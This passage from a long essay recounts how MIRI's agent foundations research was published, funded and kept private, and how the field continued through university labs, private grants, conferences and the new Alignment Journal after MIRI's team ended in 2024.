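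Soares added that his own academic papers had explained poorly what he had been confused about, and he apologised. That may help explain why Open Philanthropy's reviewers could follow the theorems in "Inductive Coherence" without seeing why anyone wanted them. He slightly overstated the lack of venues, since the TARK conference had accepted a short version of *Logical Induction* the year before.

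The researchers saved time by writing fewer papers, but they missed chances to have their work checked. A funder paid experts to read the proof about delayed forecasts, and they found gaps that a conference referee with the same expertise could have found for free.

### Keeping results private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares explained that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

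His explanation relies on "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten, Soares was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. Soares wanted to do the same for concepts such as "optimisation", and thought that early work of this kind was of little use to other people. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for the equations, and Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes.

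Soares also worried about helping people to build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He compared two mathematical advances, interval arithmetic and probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This guards against rounding errors but doesn't make the computer faster, so publishing a similar discovery about AI would be harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it heavily when they developed machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble.

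According to Soares, this uncertainty was already slowing the research. Some researchers, himself included, avoided pursuing an idea until they had considered whether it might be dangerous. Researchers reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing they discussed would be shared outside without a long process. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to publish it.

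Two of these arguments seem to conflict, since work that is useless to other people can hardly be dangerous to share. Soares could answer that an idea that is useless today may lead to something powerful in ten years. But sharing the research would be dangerous only if it were important for building AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that it was, and if they were right, secrecy prevented little harm.

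Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside comments and raise money, and its work would help other people's research less. MIRI had held off adopting the policy because of these drawbacks, but it now had more money and thought that other organisations were better placed to do outreach.

MIRI still recruited people. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. MIRI wanted engineers for new projects that involved writing software, and could assess them without asking them to read its unpublished results.

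The loss of outside checking is harder to measure, but the announcement contains an example. Soares mentioned that he had come across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about trusting one's successors and was central to Vingean reflection. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he was not spending much time on papers. Until that paper appeared, nobody outside MIRI could check the solution or build on it.

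Public work on agent foundations continued under the policy. MIRI kept studying embedded agency alongside the new projects, and the newsletter that announced the policy also announced the *Embedded Agency* series. The policy came too late to explain why academics had not taken up the work in the previous five years, although MIRI had sometimes been secretive before. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in the same announcement that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

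### The case for publishing normally

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's separation from universities did real harm. It complained of undiplomatic communication, mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, and expected more such problems. It believed safety research would go best in close contact with the latest work in machine learning.

Open Philanthropy gave no examples of researchers whom MIRI had put off, so outsiders cannot easily judge how common they were. Its complaint was about how MIRI discussed the dangers of AI, not how it presented its theorems. A logician could have disliked MIRI's warnings and still used its version of Löb's theorem. But Soares accepted part of the criticism. In a note to the 2018 announcement, he wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, and that they were no longer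 making it a priority.

In the 2016 discussion, a critic argued that good papers and the respect of other researchers would show donors that MIRI was achieving something, and were probably the only way its ideas could influence how people build AI. The critic was not persuaded that experts needed long conversations with MIRI's staff to appreciate the research, since Dewey had studied it at length and remained doubtful. The critic had also bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable, and lost when Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in 2017. However, the expert's praise for *Logical Induction* prompted that grant, which supports the critic's argument about the value of good papers.

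An academic in the same discussion, who worked in neither AI nor decision theory, was more encouraging. They said that respect for MIRI was rising and that people who might not be expected to know of its work had praised it.

### How universities treat work that crosses disciplines

MIRI's choice would be easier to defend if universities generally penalised work that falls between disciplines. Researchers have used large datasets to test whether they do.

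Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers every academic discipline. Applicants choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to give each proposal a score, d, adapting a method that biologists use to measure the variety of species in a place. A project in a single field scores 0. The score approaches 1 when a project is evenly divided between very different fields, so biology with art scores higher than biochemistry with genetics. The line they fitted to the results was:

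Chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives a chance of 20.5 per cent when d is 0 and 14.7 per cent when d is 1. The pattern held in nearly all fields and remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university. They could not tell whether assessors were biased or the proposals were weaker on average.

In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a 2015 draft of a paper published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists and about 30,000 of their articles. They scored each article from 0 to 1 by how many fields its references came from, how evenly they were spread across those fields, and how far apart the fields were. A score 0.1 higher was associated with about 7.7 per cent fewer articles over a career and about 6.9 per cent more citations. Scientists who crossed disciplines also had less predictable citations, with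 more articles that were cited often and more that were hardly cited at all.

In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey and colleagues (2017) expected referees to be part of the reason for interdisciplinary scientists' lower output, but found little evidence of this. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer in review. Among working papers that the scientists had posted online, those that later reached a journal were slightly more interdisciplinary than the rest. The researchers concluded that most of the difficulty comes earlier, when people have to learn new concepts and communicate with colleagues from other fields. The reduction in output was smaller for people who kept working with the same co-authors. Scientists who wrote separate papers for separate fields published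 more than others.

MIRI's most successful papers were those on HOL, the grain of truth and Death in Damascus. Each addressed one existing field and had an author who knew it well.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, had data on rejected papers, which Leahey and colleagues mostly lacked. They analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 science and technology journals between 2018 and 2022. They used each manuscript's title and abstract to measure how widely its topic spread across disciplines, and measured the spread of its references separately. A one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of topics went with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the spread of references went with a 0.9 point higher chance. Manuscripts on interdisciplinary topics did no worse than others if their references were equally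 broad, and journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty of either kind.

Schwarz and the computer scientists had complained that MIRI's papers entered their fields without citing the relevant work. *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey of interdisciplinary software engineering researchers by Xiang and colleagues, suggests that researchers outside MIRI face such complaints too, and that authors can do something about them. Participants also said that referees lacked expertise or judged their work to be out of scope. The survey's advice includes having a lead author who is an expert in the field of the journal or conference, as Levinstein was for "Cheating Death in Damascus".

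### Getting a place or a post

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are less likely to get a place. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Someone whose main referees worked at MIRI would often have lacked such a recommendation.

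Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts at American universities. In four of five broad areas, those whose doctoral research had crossed disciplines were less likely to be at a top university. Each 0.1 increase in interdisciplinarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the odds of a post at a top 5 per cent university by between 10.5 and 13.1 per cent. Mathematics and computing were largely an exception. Most of the PhD holders at MIRI's 2013 workshops had earned their doctorates in one of those two subjects, so this penalty was less likely to affect them.

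These studies measure how people fared when they applied for grants, submitted papers or got posts. They cannot show how many others never tried, or how those people would have fared. More than half of the people at the 2013 workshops had no doctorate, so few faculty posts were open to them whatever they studied. The studies also compare work that combines recognised disciplines. An Australian applicant can describe a project as 60 per cent philosophy and 40 per cent computer science, but that will not persuade an assessor who thinks the question is pointless.

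The penalties for interdisciplinary work are modest. A drop in the chance of a grant from about 20 per cent to 15 per cent would discourage some people, but a field would still win many grants if enough people applied. If agent foundations faced only the usual disadvantages of such work, its researchers gave up a reasonable chance of academic support by not applying more often.

### Tenure first, or research now

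A few participants in *Not real or too soft?* suggested becoming an established researcher before publishing interdisciplinary work. Leahey interviewed academics who had done something similar. They had trained in a second field after getting tenure in their first, so they had secure jobs while they learned. One, who moved between epistemology, political philosophy and mathematics, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain". Another was disappointed at not having become more productive.

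Someone who takes the academic route spends years on a doctorate and several more earning tenure. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", because he thought AI might cause a catastrophe and could not tell how soon. For someone who believed this, ten years of work on more acceptable subjects could use up most of the time available. A student who was only curious about logical uncertainty did not have this reason to hurry.

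MIRI offered a quicker way in. In a 2019 question-and-answer session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he spent about half his time on technical work and the rest on recruitment and outreach. He also managed a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. He thought his judgement had improved a lot from spending time with people who had good judgement, including his MIRI colleagues.

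Most of Shlegeris's technical work fell under the nondisclosure policy, so he warned readers that he could not answer many questions about it. The policy would also have made his work hard for a future employer to assess. He wondered, too, how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think their research direction is misguided. A tenured professor can continue despite such doubts, but MIRI's researchers depended on the confidence of its leaders. When Yudkowsky and Soares lost confidence in agent foundations, the team left.

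## Where is the work done and published now?

Refereed conferences and journals have accepted several of the field's main results, but the founding texts of FDT and UDT still seem to have no journal version.

| Work | Where it appeared | Question it answered | Who was already asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), 2015 | How can proof-checking software trust proofs about its own logic? | Specialists in software verification |
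| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016 | Can players' beliefs allow for one another's actual strategies? | Game theorists |
| *Logical Induction*, short version | TARK, 2017 | What probabilities suit a reasoner who doesn't know everything its beliefs imply? | Philosophers, logicians and economists |
| Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Does the theorem still hold if proofs have a maximum length? | Logicians |
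| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Can one theory avoid the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT? | Philosophers |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | Preprint, 2017; a philosophy journal rejected it | Which rule brings the best results to agents known to follow it? | Mostly people outside philosophy |
| Dai's posts on UDT | LessWrong, 2009–10 | What decision procedure should a programmer give an AI? | LessWrong readers |

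Each accepted work answered a question that people in the outlet's field already recognised. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, started from a dispute that philosophers were already having. Yudkowsky and Soares also addressed philosophers, but they judged decision rules by a test that many philosophers reject.

These five acceptances did not give the field a readership of its own. A logician who came across Critch's theorem would have had no reason to look for the grain of truth paper in the proceedings of an AI conference. Anyone who wanted to keep up with agent foundations had to check three conferences, two journals and a web forum.

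### A conference that three fields share

The conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) has met roughly every two years since 1986. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers attend because they all need mathematics that describes what people or machines know about one another.

Suppose two computers must start a task at the same moment but can communicate only over an unreliable line. The first sends a starting time. It can't tell that the message arrived until the second confirms it, and then the second can't tell whether the confirmation arrived. The starting time never becomes common knowledge, however many confirmations they exchange, because common knowledge requires that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Economists use the same concept when they assume that players know one another to be rational. The usual models of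 knowledge also assume logical omniscience, so a paper on how to avoid that assumption suited the conference well.

Aumann and colleagues presented their work on the absent-minded driver at TARK in 1996. "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, appeared there in 2023. No other academic meeting has suited this research as well. But TARK provides no jobs, and the people who attend work in ordinary departments. Joseph Halpern, for example, who helped to start TARK, is a professor of computer science at Cornell.

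Those departments hire people to teach their own subjects, and they judge publications by the conventions of their field. Economists and philosophers look mainly for journal articles. Computer scientists count conference papers, but they usually give less weight to papers from a small specialist meeting such as TARK than to those from a large machine learning conference. A young researcher with a good TARK paper on logical uncertainty would still have to convince a hiring committee that they were a computer scientist, an economist or a philosopher.

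### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI's researchers did not have to convince such a committee, because MIRI paid them to work on agent foundations under that name. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced on 14 June that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team but lost confidence in the work, and MIRI attributed this to how quickly AI had advanced.

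The team had not been MIRI's main focus for years. MIRI says it concentrated on engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, spent several years reconsidering its direction, and then prioritized policy and communications. In 2024 it was trying to persuade governments and the public to shut down the development of the most advanced AI.

MIRI's leaders had considered, but decided against, giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under that sponsorship, MIRI would have handled the group's legal and financial affairs while donors funded its work separately.

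A reader of the announcement was surprised by this and asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, wouldn't support research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership did not have enough hope for agent foundations in particular, although the employee thought it better that the research existed than not. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

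Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. An organisation devoted to this research could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, instead of being part of one that expected little from the research. But at the time, the researchers had not settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski, a member of the team, reported being out of a job for a little over a month and not having secured any funding. Discussions about MIRI's decision, followed by applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. Demski had set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments, but one commenter pointed out that it would take hundreds of people paying at the highest level to make up a salary.

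Demski planned to keep studying when one intelligent system can trust another, including a successor it designs. Demski had come away from MIRI with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive research, thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work significantly, and hoped to work more openly.

### A laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

Unlike Demski, Vincent Conitzer has his main appointment in a university computer science department, at Carnegie Mellon, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab began with $500,000 from that foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

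Conitzer's reasons for the research resemble MIRI's. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he notes that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike people, and that when they do, many of researchers' intuitions about game theory, decision theory and even belief "start to fall short". But he presents this work as a way to help AI systems cooperate, and computer scientists who study multi-agent systems already consider cooperation part of their subject.

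Students who want to work at FOCAL apply to the computer science department, so they earn an ordinary doctorate in computer science. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* identifies Emanuel Tewolde as one of these students. He studied how hard the absent-minded driver's problem becomes on a larger scale.

Caspar Oesterheld also completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was assistant director of the lab. He has published on Newcomb-like problems and on how AI agents interact. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on how well AI models reason about questions where nobody can check the answer (MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*). His career shows that a student can earn a degree that employers recognise while studying these problems, but not that a department would then hire that student to continue, since he went to a specialist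 organisation.

FOCAL also depends partly on grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its $500,000 grant covers 2021 to 2025. If such money ran out, the lab might have to employ fewer people, but Conitzer would still be a professor and could supervise students.

The foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024, has twelve entries, all for university researchers. Halpern, for example, received $123,682 to develop a useful definition of intention for agents and groups of agents. Most of the other projects studied cooperation with methods from machine learning or game theory. A funder could support this work through existing departments because the researchers already belonged to them.

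### Grants outside the universities

Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, runs a much smaller group. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. They want a mathematical theory of agents that learn, one that gives guarantees under clearly stated assumptions.

Part of their approach is infra-Bayesianism, which they developed for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns each event a single probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can use a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst case. If it knows only that a machine pays $1 between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, it values a turn at 40 cents and would prefer a certain 45 cents. Such an agent doesn't need one hypothesis that predicts another agent perfectly, so Kosoy and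 Appel hope to avoid the grain of truth problem.

Kosoy reported in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from five sources, including MIRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. Kosoy was asking donors to pay for a third researcher for about a year, but the appeal raised nothing.

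Much of the other support for such groups comes from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises his grants. Its evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with additional money, Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software calculates the grants from these figures. Tallinn can then adjust the results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists several grants for agent foundations:

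- $593,000 for a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat, who used to work at MIRI
- $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE)
- $202,000 for research led by James Payor
- $140,000 for CORAL

These add up to $1.18 million, about 3.4 per cent of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in that round. They show that the research continued after MIRI gave it up, and MIRI itself was to pass on half of Eisenstat's grant. Soares was one of the twelve evaluators, but the published figures do not show how he assessed these applications.

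The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to send all this money through charities outside universities. It could have sent some to a university, since it recommended grants for research groups at Toronto and Cornell in the same round. At the rate CORAL had been spending, its $140,000 would last about four months. The fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round and planned to announce the recipients that autumn.

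Governments have also begun to fund alignment research on a larger scale. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund supported by several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. More than 800 applicants had competed for these grants. AISI says the grants offered in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

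UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) invited work in two subjects that agent foundations draws on, and someone studying program equilibrium could reasonably have applied. When UK AISI announced the successful projects, it mentioned mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but did not single out agent foundations. The announcement leaves open whether a few of the grants support such work under another name or none do.

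A grant of this kind can pay a researcher for a year or two, but CORAL, AFFINE and Eisenstat's programme cannot award doctorates or offer tenure. To earn a doctorate, a student who joined one of them would also need a university place and a supervisor there willing to count the work towards a thesis.

### Meetings and their proceedings

The researchers meet regularly. Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment, arranged a conference called Agent Foundations 2026 for 2–6 March at Carnegie Mellon. It planned for about 35 people and described the event as the third in a series. Iliad's announced topics included logical induction, decision theory, causality and bounded optimality. Hosting a week-long conference, however, commits a university to very little.

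Iliad's main event is larger and broader. According to its announcement, Iliad expected 150 to 200 people in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August 2026. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and lead sessions. Topics included agent foundations, theories of how neural networks learn, and methods for supervising AI systems. AFFINE instead held an intensive retreat where participants tutored one another. In its account of the retreat, AFFINE argued that researchers still cannot state the core problems of alignment satisfactorily.

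Iliad also publishes refereed proceedings and aimed to complete the reviews within two months. For its 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, it paid reviewers and asked one of them to write a second abstract for each accepted paper, describing the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues reprinted three of these abstracts in *An Alignment Journal*, including one for a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory (UDT).

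Demski's paper is about when an agent following UDT would keep following it rather than rewrite itself. This required a definition of a fair decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had been unable to give for FDT. Demski's definition divides the world into the inside of the agent, its boundary and its environment. It also requires that the agent can pass messages to itself in certain ways, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself just to coordinate its choices. Demski then proved that in certain fair problems an agent following UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

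The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, thought its definition of fairness could help people compare decision theories more generally. He also warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the framework suits UDT better than theories that update on what the agent observes. This makes it less useful for deciding between the two kinds of theory, which is what philosophers would most want to use it for. Even so, UDT had now been refereed, and readers could see the referee's opinion. For FDT, they had to wait until Schwarz published his referee report on a blog.

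### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, are building a permanent journal on a similar model, Alignment Journal, and serve as its managing editors. To explain why alignment research needed its own journal, Alignment Journal described traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with the problems, and machine learning conferences as too concerned with short-term improvements in performance. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get thorough expert scrutiny.

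Alignment Journal lists "decision theory, game theory, and agent foundations" among the subjects it particularly welcomes. A paper must make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The journal has three main criteria for acceptance. The claims must be correct, they must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and some alignment researchers should have nothing more useful to read at the time.

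These rules would help with some of the difficulties MIRI's researchers described. The editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain the failure. Yudkowsky's example of utility indifference, the failed proposal for an off switch, might have qualified. Strict novelty is not always necessary, so Soares could have submitted a careful account of how he became less confused about something. But the editors will decline agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also expect proofs to be correct, so the paper on delayed forecasts would have needed the same repairs.

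The managing editors plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 for each paper. Under one possible scheme, the basic fee would be $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 for each week before the deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer's abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

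Researchers will also be able to volunteer to review a particular submission. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find suitable reviewers for MIRI's papers, and volunteers might include people an editor would not think of. The editors would still have to check that the volunteers were competent and impartial.

The journal's eight senior editors, who have authority over what it publishes, include Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London. Its seven advisers include Conitzer, Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Several of these people have secure university posts, but their universities appointed them for work in established subjects.

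The journal has no such security. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, is paying for its first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given additional support. The journal is legally housed at Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that also houses Iliad. The same few organisations therefore support much of the field's research, its meetings and its journal.

By late summer 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. As of early December there seems to have been no public announcement of open submissions or a first article.

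Publishing there may also put young academics at a disadvantage. An accepted paper cannot appear in another journal or conference, unless it is an expanded version of an earlier conference paper. A philosopher who published a strong paper on FDT there could not also publish it in a journal that hiring committees already respect. The managing editors recognised that researchers might be reluctant to take this risk with a new journal.

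They are also cautious about philosophy. When the project was first announced, a reader asked whether it would consider very speculative philosophy, including ideas not yet clear even to their author, and suggested Yudkowsky's manuscript on timeless decision theory as a possible submission. Riedel replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. Riedel also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective standards, because even a slight reputation for softness could damage it early on. Separate sections for mathematical and philosophical work might help, but would be hard to get right.

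Riedel did not want to exclude important work, and invited people to collect examples of the kind of philosophy the journal should accept. The scope the journal later published includes moral philosophy. But an author who argues about what "rational" means, without a theorem or a precise framework, may find the new journal about as hard to publish in as the old ones.

In August 2026, LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) announced a free journal covering decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI, which gives philosophers who write mathematically another place to publish. A paper on UDT would fall within the journal's scope. The referees would presumably expect what Schwarz expected, including a full account of how UDT relates to earlier theories such as Meacham's.
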